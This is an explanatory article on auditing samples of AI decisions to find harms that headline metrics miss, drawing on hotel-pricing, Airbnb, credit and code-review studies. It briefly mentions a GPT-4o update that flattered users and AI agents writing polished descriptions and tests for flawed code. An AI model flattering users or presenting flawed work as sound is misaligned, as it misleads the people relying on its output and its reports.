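# Auditing samples of accepted, rejected and corrected AI decisions to find hidden side effects

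## What it means to audit a sample of AI decisions

In an audit of a sample of AI decisions, people select some of the decisions an AI system made over a period, examine each one and what resulted from it, and draw conclusions about the whole set. Companies and public bodies let AI systems set prices, screen job applicants, block suspicious payments and settle claims. These systems often make too many decisions for anyone to review individually, so most of what managers know about them comes from totals.

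Organisations usually judge an AI system's success mainly by one figure, the headline metric, such as revenue, the number of tasks completed, or conversion (the share of visitors who buy). A side effect is a harm that the system causes and the headline metric does not measure. For example, pricing software might raise a hotel's revenue but attract guests whom the hotel cannot serve well, and a redesigned booking page might sell more rooms but lead to more cancellations. Reviewing individual decisions is one way to look for such side effects.

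Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against existing standards. They distinguish internal audits, which an organisation's own staff carry out, from external ones, and report that outsiders tend to distrust internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. Either kind of team can review a sample of decisions, provided it has a good enough record of each case to judge it.

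### The decision and its record

An algorithmic decision is an output of a computer system that decides, or proposes, what happens in one case, such as one applicant, one payment or one room on one night. The European Union's AI Act is about as broad, since its definition of an AI system lists recommendations and decisions among the outputs, along with predictions and content (reproduced in *Article 12* of the online edition, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

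Banks use a cut-off score to turn a model's prediction into a decision. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), guidance for examiners at the US deposit insurer whose substance dates from 2007, defines this as the score below which a bank extends no credit and at or above which it does. The bank chooses the cut-off by weighing extra approvals against extra losses, while the model produces each applicant's score. If a bank with a cut-off of 700 refuses an applicant who scores 695, a reviewer who thinks the refusal was wrong has to examine both the score and the cut-off.

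AI agents carry out a task through a series of steps, such as searches and calls to other software, which makes it harder to define a single decision. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulated a chain of four steps, in which one step fetched information and a later one acted on it, and compared two rules for identifying the step responsible for the result. The first rule, which selects the step where the outcome became inevitable, identified the acting step every time. The second, which selects the step whose own choice made the difference, usually identified the fetching step, and the two rules disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. The simplest approach for a sample audit is to treat the final result as the decision and the steps as part of its record.

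That record needs the inputs, the output, the version of the system, the person's response and the later outcome. The inputs are the information the system had at the time, which may differ from what the database holds now. The output has to come with the rule that turned it into an action. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes a payment with a risk score of 0.72 that passes because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment proves fraudulent, an investigator has to establish whether the model scored it badly or 0.75 was the wrong threshold for that type of payment, and can't do so from a log that records only "passed". The version matters because developers keep changing the software. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats a log without a usable link to the version as a defect, since nobody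 can reproduce the decision from it.

Records tend to be weakest on human involvement. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, the usual logs capture inputs, outputs, versions and errors, but not when a person exercised oversight or who owned the final decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose developers spent about 32 hours setting up a logging tool. They could then trace what their AI features had done, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who had checked a result. Identifying that person would have meant changing how users sign in, which might have caused data privacy problems.

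The outcome has to be what actually happened, not what the system says about its own work. Suppose an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, guidance from the AI developer Anthropic, treats the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. Solozobov points out that outcomes may arrive months after the decision or never, so somebody has to go back and attach them to the decision.

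European law does not yet require most of this. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires automatic logs only for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and health care. It requires the names of the people who verified a result only for certain biometric systems. Mahale recounts that in July 2026 the EU postponed the logging requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one large class of high-risk systems. The date for the other class is 2 August 2028.

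### Two meanings of "accepted" and "rejected"

"Rejected" can describe either the system's decision on a case or a person's response to that decision. A rejected loan applicant is someone the bank turned down, while a hotel manager who rejects a price is turning down the software's advice. A reviewer who confuses the two meanings will pull the wrong files, so the audit has to keep them separate.

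From here on, "refusal" means the system's own decision to turn a case down, such as a blocked payment, a denied claim or a declined loan. "Accepted", "rejected" and "corrected" describe what happened to the system's decision afterwards. An accepted decision took effect unchanged, whether a person agreed to it or nobody intervened. A rejected decision never took effect, because a person or a later check turned it down. A corrected decision took effect after a person changed it. The system can approve or refuse a case, and either decision can then be accepted, rejected or corrected, which makes six combinations. The examples below all concern a credit card application.

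| System's verdict | Accepted | Rejected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The score clears the cut-off and the bank issues the card. | An officer learns of a recent bankruptcy and declines the applicant. | An officer issues the card with a limit of $2,000 where the system had set $5,000. |
| Refuse | The score falls short and the bank sends a refusal. | An officer sees proof of income that the score left out and issues the card. | An officer upholds the refusal of an ordinary card but offers one secured by a deposit. |

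So an accepted decision can be bad news for the applicant, and a rejected one good news.

Banks already count some of these combinations. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) defines a high-side override as the bank declining an applicant the system would approve, and a low-side override as the bank approving an applicant the system would decline. The high-side rate is a share of the applicants the system would approve, and the low-side rate is a share of those it would decline. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants reach the cut-off and staff decline 30 of them, while staff approve 40 of the 400 who fall short. The high-side rate is 5 percent and the low-side rate is 10 percent. The overall rate of 7 percent doesn't show that staff overturn refusals twice as often as approvals. These rates also leave out corrections such as a lower credit limit. The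 Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, includes them by classifying overrides as modifications or cancellations, as well as by direction.

Some cases, such as recommendations that nobody responds to, don't fit the table well, and whoever runs a review has to decide beforehand how to count them. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied almost 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual room prices from nine hotels. Managers could accept a recommendation with a single click but had to go through several screens to enter their own price. Recommendations changed about every seven days and managers changed prices about every 35, so many recommendations lapsed and the old price stayed in place. These recommendations never took effect, but nobody rejected them either, so they are best counted separately as unanswered. Garcia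 and colleagues also mention pricing firms whose software automatically applies a new price if it falls within an agreed range, in which case no response amounts to acceptance.

Timing also makes decisions harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. If someone reverses a decision weeks after it took effect, the decision still counts as accepted, and the reversal is part of its outcome. People can also intervene before there is any output. *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction*, a report from the hotel marketing association HSMAI, distinguishes overriding the output from overriding the inputs, as when a manager changes the assumptions about demand. If the manager then accepts the new recommendation unchanged, the decision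 counts as accepted, and the record should show the changed assumptions.

### How a sample audit differs from other checks

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that the word "audit" has come to cover very different work, from journalists' investigations to tests inside a company. An organisation may well have several kinds of check already and wonder why it should read individual cases too.

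Only testing before release can stop a fault before it affects anyone. Developers run the system on cases they have prepared, as often as they like. Banks test scoring models in a similar way, by holding back some of the accounts they gathered for building the model and checking whether it ranks those correctly. But the developers choose the cases, and Anthropic warns of false confidence when the tests do not match real use.

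Once the system is running, staff can track total approvals, errors, overrides and revenue across every decision as it comes in. This lets them spot a sudden jump that a quarterly sample would catch far too late. However, the totals include only what somebody thought to count. Banks also compare a model's forecasts with what borrowers later did, but only for the behaviour the modellers set out to predict. If a customer keeps up the card payments by falling behind on the rent, the bank still records a good account.

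Complaints and appeals can reveal harm that no one in the organisation had imagined. An appeal can also correct the decision for the person affected, which a sample audit does not aim to do. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports are good for discovering harm but that someone has to aggregate them before anyone can act on them. Complaints and appeals are also unrepresentative. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems. People who do not know that software decided their case seldom complain. Applicants who got the credit card have no refusal to appeal against, even if the credit limit is more than they can afford.

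A compliance check has the narrower aim of establishing whether a system meets written requirements. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes a strict form, the criterion audit, in which an independent outsider tests the system against public criteria and discloses at least part of the result. New York City, for instance, requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The public can rely on such an audit more than on a company's review of itself. Yet a system can satisfy every criterion and still do harm that no criterion mentions. Solozobov similarly distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that would let someone judge whether the process was adequate to the risks.

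In a sample audit, reviewers choose decisions at random and read each one alongside its outcome, so they also see cases that passed every test, set off no alarm and drew no complaint. Because they know how they drew the sample, they can estimate how common a fault is among all the decisions. Anthropic advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week, but notes that manual reading is slow, coverage is inconsistent and reviewers tire. Random selection helps only with coverage. A sample of ordinary size will also usually miss a harm that occurs in one case in many thousands.

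### An invented hotel

This hotel example and all its figures are invented. The hotel uses a pricing system whose headline metric is booked revenue, the value of the reservations that guests make. In one quarter the system makes 10,000 rate recommendations, each for one type of room on one arrival date. The software requires managers to answer every recommendation. They accept 7,000, reject 2,000 and correct 1,000, and booked revenue rises.

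Suppose the system recommends raising the price of a double room on a Saturday in May from €140 to €165. If the manager accepts the recommendation, the room goes on sale at €165. If the manager rejects it, the price stays at €140, and nobody will learn how the room would have sold at €165. If the manager corrects it to €150, the room goes on sale at €150. In this invented system, which never refuses guests, the 2,000 rejected decisions are prices that managers turned down.

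These totals don't establish that the system is a success, even though revenue is up and managers went along with it seven times in ten. A click is weak evidence of agreement. In the real hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, 66.5 percent of managers' price changes copied the recommendation exactly, and the share was 84 percent where the old price had matched the earlier recommendation. Copying also took the least work. A rejection is weak evidence that the recommendation was wrong, since the manager may have been mistaken. And the invented hotel books the same revenue whether the guest at €165 leaves content, cancels a week before arrival, or spends the weekend asking the front desk for a different room. An audit therefore checks whether any of these 10,000 decisions did harm that the revenue figure does not count.

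## How a rising metric can hide a harm

### Errors and side effects

An error is a decision that misses the system's own target when another output, based on the same information, would have served that target better. A side effect lies outside the headline metric, so even a decision that serves the target well can contribute to one. If the software at the invented hotel prices a room at €165 when it would have sold at €150, and the room stays empty, the price was an error. Now suppose the software offers a family rate that fills three double rooms, but the parents discover on arrival that a cot does not fit. The offer served the revenue target, but it contributed to a side effect, because the front desk spends the evening moving families around.

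Kim, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Potential Customer Support Needs and Optimizing Search Ranking* that a booking on Airbnb, the home-rental platform, is more likely to need customer support when both guest and host are new, since neither knows how Airbnb works. A ranking system designed to increase bookings makes no error when it shows a new guest a new host's home and the guest books it, even though that booking is more likely to need support. An error can also cause a side effect, as when Michigan's automated fraud system wrongly accused people of cheating on unemployment benefits and left them in hardship.

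Harm often comes from a combination of decisions that would each be harmless alone. Suppose the hypothetical hotel can check in two coach parties an evening and the software sells rooms to five. Each sale is right by the revenue target, and any two of them would have caused no trouble. A reviewer who asks only whether each decision was wrong will find no errors, so the reviewer also has to ask what happened afterwards and who was harmed.

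A harm counts as a side effect only if the headline metric leaves it out and the system caused it. If a hotel counts all bookings and its system causes more cancellations, the lost revenue is a side effect. It would not be one if the hotel counted only bookings that nobody cancels, because the loss would already lower the figure. A cancellation because of flu is not a side effect either, since the guest would have cancelled at any price.

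A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but it may cause as many side effects, or more, because it optimizes the same incomplete metric more effectively. There are at least five ways a metric can rise without reflecting a harm.

### Reading the metric too early

Suppose the invented hotel lets an AI system redesign its booking page. The figures below are invented long-run averages, so some include half a guest.

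| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bookings | 100 | 110 |
| Share of bookings cancelled | 15% | 25% |
| Cancellations | 15 | 27.5 |
| Completed stays | 85 | 82.5 |
| Earned at €100 per stay | €8,500 | €8,250 |
| Lost at €10 per cancellation | €150 | €275 |
| Value to the hotel | €8,350 | €7,975 |

Conversion rises from 10 to 11 percent of visitors, but the value to the hotel falls by 4.5 percent. Anyone who looks at the figures on the day of booking sees only the increase.

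The hotel can calculate how many cancellations it could have tolerated. If *c* is the share of bookings that guests cancel, the average booking is worth 100(1 − *c*) − 10*c* euros, or 100 − 110*c*. This is €83.50 on the old page and €72.50 on the new one. With 110 bookings, the new page earns more than the old one only if *c* stays below about 21.9 percent. Completed stays could also rise while earnings fell. At a cancellation rate of 22.5 percent, the hotel would have 85.25 stays, slightly more than before, but would earn only €8,277.50.

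The new page brings 10 extra bookings and 12.5 extra cancellations. Even if all 10 extra bookings were cancelled, at least 2.5 cancellations must come from customers who would have kept their bookings under the old page. A reviewer who looked only for poor-quality extra customers would miss those cancellations.

Airbnb has faced the same delay on a large scale. In August 2025 it introduced Reserve Now, Pay Later in the United States, which lets guests reserve some homes without paying anything upfront. According to The Business Times' *Airbnb sees strong demand as US travel fuels bookings beat* (2025), the company warned that some guests might cancel closer to their stay, possibly in a later quarter than the booking. If a guest books in September and cancels in November, the booking still inflates the third quarter's figures, and the cancellation lowers the fourth quarter's.

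A year later, MarketBeat's *Airbnb Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reported that the feature had added a net 3 percent to the nights booked in the third quarter, raising growth in total nights and seats booked from about 13 percent to 16 percent. The platform's cancellation rate had also risen, from roughly 16 percent to about 19 percent, and Airbnb's chief financial officer, Ellie Mertz, expected the feature's net benefit to shrink in the fourth quarter as more cancellations came in. The feature still appears to have been a gain for Airbnb, and other factors may have contributed to the rise in cancellations. But anyone who took the third-quarter figure as final would have overestimated the gain.

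The remedy is to wait. Kim and colleagues had to choose an attribution window, the number of days to wait after a booking before recording whether it needed support. A longer window catches more cases, because guests may need help at any time up to checkout or even later, but it also delays experiment results and rules out using the most recent data. In another Airbnb study, *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024), Haldar, Zhang and colleagues waited 120 days after an experiment ended before counting the trips that guests had rated five stars.

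### Changing who comes

A price or an approval rule affects which people respond as well as how many. Suppose the invented hotel's software finds that a cheap group rate fills 12 rooms that would otherwise be empty on a Saturday, at €120 each. Booked revenue rises by €1,440. The groups stay up late, the hotel refunds €60 each to eight other guests, and ten regular guests, who would each have brought in another €150, do not return. These losses total €1,980, which is more than the added revenue. The software predicted demand for the rate correctly, but the hotel could not serve the groups well alongside its usual guests.

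Economists have studied a version of this problem, adverse selection, in which the terms of an offer attract the customers who cost the most to serve, and the seller can't tell them apart beforehand. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, showed why a bank may earn less by charging more. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning:

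- Half the applicants have a safe project that turns a loan of €100 into €120 for certain. The other half have a risky one that pays €150 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, which also averages €120.
- At an interest rate of 20 percent, both kinds are willing to borrow. The safe borrowers repay €120 and the risky ones repay €96 on average, so the bank gets back €108 per loan and makes €8.
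- At 25 percent, the safe borrowers drop out, because they would owe more than their project earns. The risky borrowers stay, because they owe nothing when they fail and still come out ahead when they succeed. They repay €125 four times out of five, or €100 on average, and the bank's profit disappears.

A bank that judged its pricing software by the interest rate on new loans would record an improvement whenever that rate rose. Stiglitz and Weiss concluded, however, that a bank may prefer to turn away people who are willing to pay a higher rate. Their result depends on the type of contract. The abstract of *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) notes later work in which this credit rationing disappears from Stiglitz and Weiss's 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares in their projects instead of borrowing.

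The same thing can happen in insurance. Suppose an insurer has 90 healthy customers who each cost €200 a year and 10 ill ones who each cost €2,000. At a premium of €400, it collects €40,000, pays out €38,000 and keeps €2,000. Its software then raises the premium to €450, and 50 of the healthy customers leave because they decide the cover is no longer worth it. The insurer now collects €22,500 and pays out €28,000, so it loses €5,500 even though its average premium has risen by 12.5 percent.

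In these examples, the damage comes partly from people leaving or never applying. Reviewers who read only current customers' files would see ill people making valid claims and might find nothing wrong in any file. To recognise the problem, they would have to compare these customers with those from before the price change.

### Costs that fall on someone else

Companies often judge a team by a metric that leaves out the costs its work creates for other teams. At the invented hotel, the revenue manager is responsible for booked revenue, while the front desk handles complaints. If a new rate brings in €2,000 more a month but creates 90 extra hours of front-desk work at €25 an hour, the hotel is €250 a month worse off. The revenue manager can still truthfully report a success, and the front-desk staff, who notice only that they are busier, may not connect this with the rate.

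The cost can also fall on people outside the company. Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb’s Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, an analysis for holiday-rental managers, argues that Airbnb is making it easier for guests to book even if this means more risk for hosts. Under the pay-later scheme, guests can put off full payment until shortly before free cancellation ends. If a guest cancels at that point, the host has kept the dates off the market for weeks and may not find another guest. Airbnb's total bookings can still rise because other hosts gain bookings, but those gains don't compensate the host who lost one.

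An audit can find such harms only if it includes records from outside the team that owns the system. For the hotel, that means linking each price decision to front-desk notes and refunds as well as the booking.

### Averages that hide a group

A total can rise while a small group does much worse. Suppose 100 of the invented hotel's 1,000 visitors use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud for people who can't see it. With the old booking page, 10 of them book, along with 90 of the other 900. The new page has buttons that the screen reader can't identify, so bookings from screen-reader users fall to 2. Bookings from everyone else rise to 105, which raises the total by 7 percent, from 100 to 107.

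A system that learns from past choices can neglect a minority without any such fault. *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happened in Airbnb's search. The model compared homes in pairs and ranked one above the other if it expected that home to get more than half of the bookings. The paper roughly divides guests into 80 percent who leaned toward affordable homes and 20 percent who leaned toward quality. The majority's preference determined every position on the first page of results, rather than 80 percent of them. The model also learned only from people who booked, so the preferences of visitors who left without booking remained hidden.

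An average can also mislead people trying to fix the system. Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, noticed that guests tended to book homes cheaper than the median price in their search results. They inferred that the ranking should favour cheaper homes more strongly, and tried three ways to make it do so. The first lowered the average price of results by 5.7 percent but cut bookings by 1.5 percent. The second cut bookings by 1.6 percent, and the third, which only nudged the model toward lower prices, still cut them by 0.67 percent.

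The researchers then took the homes from individual searches, varied each home's price while keeping everything else fixed, and plotted how the model's score changed. In randomly selected searches, the model already scored homes higher when they were cheaper. The researchers also split the original figures by city and found that the gap between displayed and booked prices was much larger in less popular cities, many of them in developing markets. They suspected that the model was applying a balance of price and quality that suited the most popular destinations. A redesigned model that took more account of the search itself, including its location, raised bookings by 0.6 percent.

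This is good evidence that examining individual cases can correct a wrong conclusion drawn from an average. However, the researchers were studying the model's scores rather than harm to guests, and they needed the split by city to find where the problem was.

### Stand-in metrics

Some metrics would mislead even with complete data and no delay, because they stand in for an aim that is harder to measure. Clicks are a common example. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranking model that Airbnb once trained on both bookings and long clicks, meaning clicks after which a guest spent time on a home's page. Long clicks rose but bookings did not. Tan, Tang and colleagues consider this a worse result for guests, who have to put in more effort for each booking.

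They also found that homes with higher click rates tended to have higher rates of cancellation and of hosts turning guests down. This suggests that a system rewarded only for clicks would favour homes where bookings are more likely to fail, though the correlation doesn't establish that clicks lead to cancellations.

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reports that more accurate models at the travel site Booking.com did not necessarily bring more business value. One reason was that teams could optimize a substitute such as clicks too far, until extra clicks no longer led to purchases. Approval ratings have the same weakness, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

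Airbnb resolved about 40 percent of customer support issues without a human agent in the third quarter of 2026, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026). Its support cost per booking fell by more than 17 percent. If a company counted every conversation that never reached a human as "resolved", customers who gave up without getting help would improve the figure.

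### How Airbnb widened its measure

Airbnb has responded to some of these problems by changing its ranking objective. Tan and colleagues describe the main objective for stays as an uncancelled booking, meaning one that the host accepts and neither side cancels before check-in. For the invented hotel, this measure would have fallen from 85 to 82.5 while conversion rose.

Their system estimates the chance of each step toward a successful booking, such as a click, a visit to the payment page and a request to the host. It separately estimates the chances that the host will reject the request, that the host will cancel and that the guest will cancel. During training, it treats all three outcomes as worse than the guest never clicking on the home. In an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, the system raised the number of guests with an uncancelled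 booking by 0.61 percent.

But an uncancelled booking can still go badly, for example if the guest arrives to find no hot water and has to call customer support. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict, at the time of booking, whether a booking would need support. Given one past booking that had needed support and one that had not, the model assigned the first a higher risk about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

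They then added a term to the ranking score:

new score = old score + α × log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the booking will need support. The logarithm is zero when *p* is zero and falls as *p* rises, so riskier matches move down the list. The logarithm is about −0.02 at a risk of 2 percent and about −0.11 at 10 percent. The number α sets the weight of this term relative to the rest of the score.

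A larger α meant fewer bookings that needed support, but also fewer bookings in total. Airbnb tried several values in A/B tests and launched one that reduced bookings needing support by 3.7 percent and host cancellations by 2.7 percent, without hurting the overall conversion rate. The improvement covers only problems that lead to a need for support. If a guest put up with a bad stay and never contacted anyone, that booking would still have counted as a success in the model's training.

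### Guardrail metrics and the harm nobody has named

A guardrail metric is a second figure that must not worsen beyond a set limit while the organisation pursues the headline metric. In the invented example, the hotel could have decided to reject the new booking page if it raised the cancellation rate by more than 2 percentage points. The hotel would then have rejected the page, because the rate rose by 10 points.

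Guardrails don't make case review unnecessary, but they have two advantages over it. Software can calculate them quickly for every decision, whereas case review is slow. In an A/B test, guardrails also provide evidence of cause, because people are assigned to versions at random. A reviewer who reads about one cancelled booking usually can't tell whether the guest would have cancelled anyway.

This objection is largely right when someone has already identified a harm and found a way to measure it. Airbnb knew, without having to read individual bookings, that its pay-later option might increase cancellations, and it tested for this before the wider launch. In February 2026 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said cancellations had risen modestly but within the range the company expected from the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Airbnb Expands Pay Later Program to Properties Worldwide* (2026).

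Guardrails still need careful design and some human judgement. InfoQ (2021) reported that Airbnb's guardrail system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and that after review the company stopped about five of them and let the other 20 or so continue.

The absence of an alarm may also be weak evidence of safety. Suppose the invented hotel had tried each booking page on just 1,000 visitors. With only about 100 bookings per page, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the cancellation rate would run from roughly −1 to +21 points. The data would be compatible with both no change and a severe increase in cancellations. Analysts can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out a worsening larger than the agreed margin, and an inferiority test to check whether they show any worsening. The page would fail the non-inferiority test at any sensible margin, and a cautious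 hotel would collect more data before launching it.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends using both tests, partly to guard against margins that are too generous. If the hotel allowed cancellations to rise by 5 points and a large experiment put the true rise between 2 and 4, the page would pass the non-inferiority test despite the clear increase. The inferiority test would alert the managers to it.

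How an organisation counts its failures also matters. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) distinguishes the share of all runs that end in a guardrail violation from the share among runs where the method selected an option. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments, 60 lead to a launch, and three of those launches breach a guardrail. The failure rate is 3 percent of experiments but 5 percent of launches, and customers experience only the launches.

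Better statistics don't help with a harm that nobody has thought to measure. The invented hotel doesn't track whether cots fit in its rooms. It could set guardrails on cancellations, refunds and page speed, meet them all, and still sell families with babies double rooms that are too small for a cot.

Broad measures such as ratings and repeat bookings offer partial protection, since many harms will eventually lower them. But a harm must be large enough to move the total and must affect people the measure includes. A host's loss of a weekend's income, for example, does not show up in guests' ratings. Broad measures also give little indication of what went wrong, so someone still has to examine individual cases.

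In their study of maps, Haldar and colleagues changed Airbnb's search map to leave out homes that were much less likely to be booked than the best ones. In a test with 34 million searchers in each group, uncancelled bookings rose by 1.9 percent and five-star trips by 2 percent. Some people at Airbnb wondered whether the gain was so large because users were finding good homes more easily, or because the emptier map made them panic that few homes were left. The metrics could not show which explanation was right.

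The team compared the full map with two reduced ones that showed equally few homes. One kept the homes most likely to be booked, and the other removed homes at random. If scarcity alone drove bookings, the random version should have gained them too. Instead, its bookings were 1.5 percent lower than the full map's, and the researchers concluded that urgency had played no part. A larger loss from having fewer choices could have hidden a small effect of urgency, but scarcity was clearly not the main cause.

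An experiment answered this question without any review of individual bookings, but somebody had to think of the question first. Reviewers can come up with such questions by reading cases. At the invented hotel, a reviewer who reads 50 accepted family-rate decisions alongside the front-desk notes might find six complaints about cots. The hotel can then count cot complaints across all its bookings, set a limit and leave the routine checking to software. If the front desk never wrote the complaints down, the reviewer will probably miss them too.

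## Accepted decisions: checking the apparent successes

Reviewers are most tempted to skip the accepted decisions, because these are often the largest group, as with the invented hotel's 7,000 accepted prices, and nobody has objected to them. The case for skipping them has three premises: people accept decisions that are good, someone examined each decision before accepting it, and an examination would have revealed any harm.

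The argument can fail even if its premises are only partly false. Suppose 1,000 of the hotel's 10,000 recommendations would cause a harm that booked revenue does not measure. The table gives three invented examples of how well managers might recognise these harmful recommendations.

| How well managers spot the harm | Harmless recommendations accepted (of 9,000) | Harmful recommendations accepted (of 1,000) | Harmful share of accepted decisions |
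|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6,300 | 700 | 10% |
| A little | 6,480 | 520 | 7.4% |
| Well | 6,750 | 250 | 3.6% |

Managers accept 7,000 recommendations in every row, so the hotel can't tell from its acceptance rate which row describes it. Even if managers are good at spotting the harm, they accept 250 harmful decisions, and a reviewer who reads only rejected and corrected decisions will see none of them.

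### Whether people accept only what is good

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, typically by following it without checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result, both of which end up among the accepted decisions. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a claims officer pays an inflated bill because the software recommended payment. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the software did not flag, such as a duplicate claim.

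Agreement with a wrong answer does not prove automation bias, since the person might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists, describes a stricter measure, the share of cases in which someone first judges correctly and then follows wrong advice. Most organisations can't calculate this from their logs, which don't record what the person thought before seeing the output.

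Agreement can also entrench a mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, which the researchers call false confirmation. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. An auditor therefore can't treat agreement between an officer and a system as two independent opinions.

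People also let errors stand when correcting them is inconvenient. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Correcting a suggestion also takes more effort than accepting it in many workplaces, including the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied.

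Other evidence suggests that people trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public, and recorded automation bias in 9.0 percent of one group and 3.9 percent of the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people miss what a system fails to flag. It is good evidence that people don't accept everything a machine proposes. But someone who distrusts a system in general will reject good and bad advice alike, so the decisions they accept may be no better than the rest.

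Software development provides the best measurements from real work, because many projects publish a record of every proposed change and whether a maintainer (someone in charge of the code) merged it, meaning accepted it into the project. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 changes that AI agents proposed to popular Python projects and that maintainers merged or closed without comment. The researchers ran automatic checking tools on the code before and after each change. About 37 percent of the changes made the code more complex, and 31 percent increased the number of quality warnings. Hasan and colleagues concluded that accepted and rejected changes were too alike for these measurements to explain the maintainers' choices.

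Maintainers in the same study did tend to turn down the worse code from OpenAI's Codex agent, which had written 4,557 of the changes. Among these, 29.8 percent of the accepted changes increased the number of warnings, compared with 46.6 percent of the rejected ones. However, maintainers merged 95.7 percent of Codex's changes overall. These figures imply that they merged about 93 percent of the changes that added warnings and 97 percent of the others, so acceptance was only very weak evidence of quality.

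*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examined 438 AI-written changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Maintainers merged 322 of them, including 129 that introduced quality warnings and 27 that introduced security warnings. Many of the quality warnings concerned trivial matters such as overlong lines, and most of the security warnings concerned risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities. Merged changes often removed old warnings too. Still, maintainers regularly accepted drawbacks that a standard tool could have flagged, though this is not evidence that the merged code harmed anyone.

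People may also be judging something other than quality. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code, who said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and someone who would take responsibility for it afterwards. These conditions are sensible, but Rahman and colleagues distinguish a change that is easy to review from one that is correct. An AI agent can produce a polished description and a set of tests for code that still has problems.

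### Whether anyone examined the decision

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found no recorded review for 61 percent and only AI reviewers for another 23 percent. The remaining 16 percent had some human review, but the researchers counted even a short "looks good to me", and more than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent.

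The lack of review does not seem to be limited to AI-written code. In projects that had both kinds, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the AI-written changes and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones. Duma and colleagues also stress that a maintainer may read a change carefully and leave no comment. Auditors should therefore count "no record of examination" as a separate category. If a bank's auditors find that officers opened the file in only 2,000 of 7,000 accepted cases, the auditors should report results for those 2,000 separately from the other 5,000.

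Review can also become less thorough while a system appears to be succeeding. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output by merged changes per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

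The number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The headline metric measured the doubling of output but not the decline in human review.

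AI review may make up for part of that loss. However, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 projects, found that some ways of involving AI agents in review were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

### What a revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the company's reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes. If less scrutiny had let in much more bad code, that share should have risen. They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written code soon after merging it. In the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

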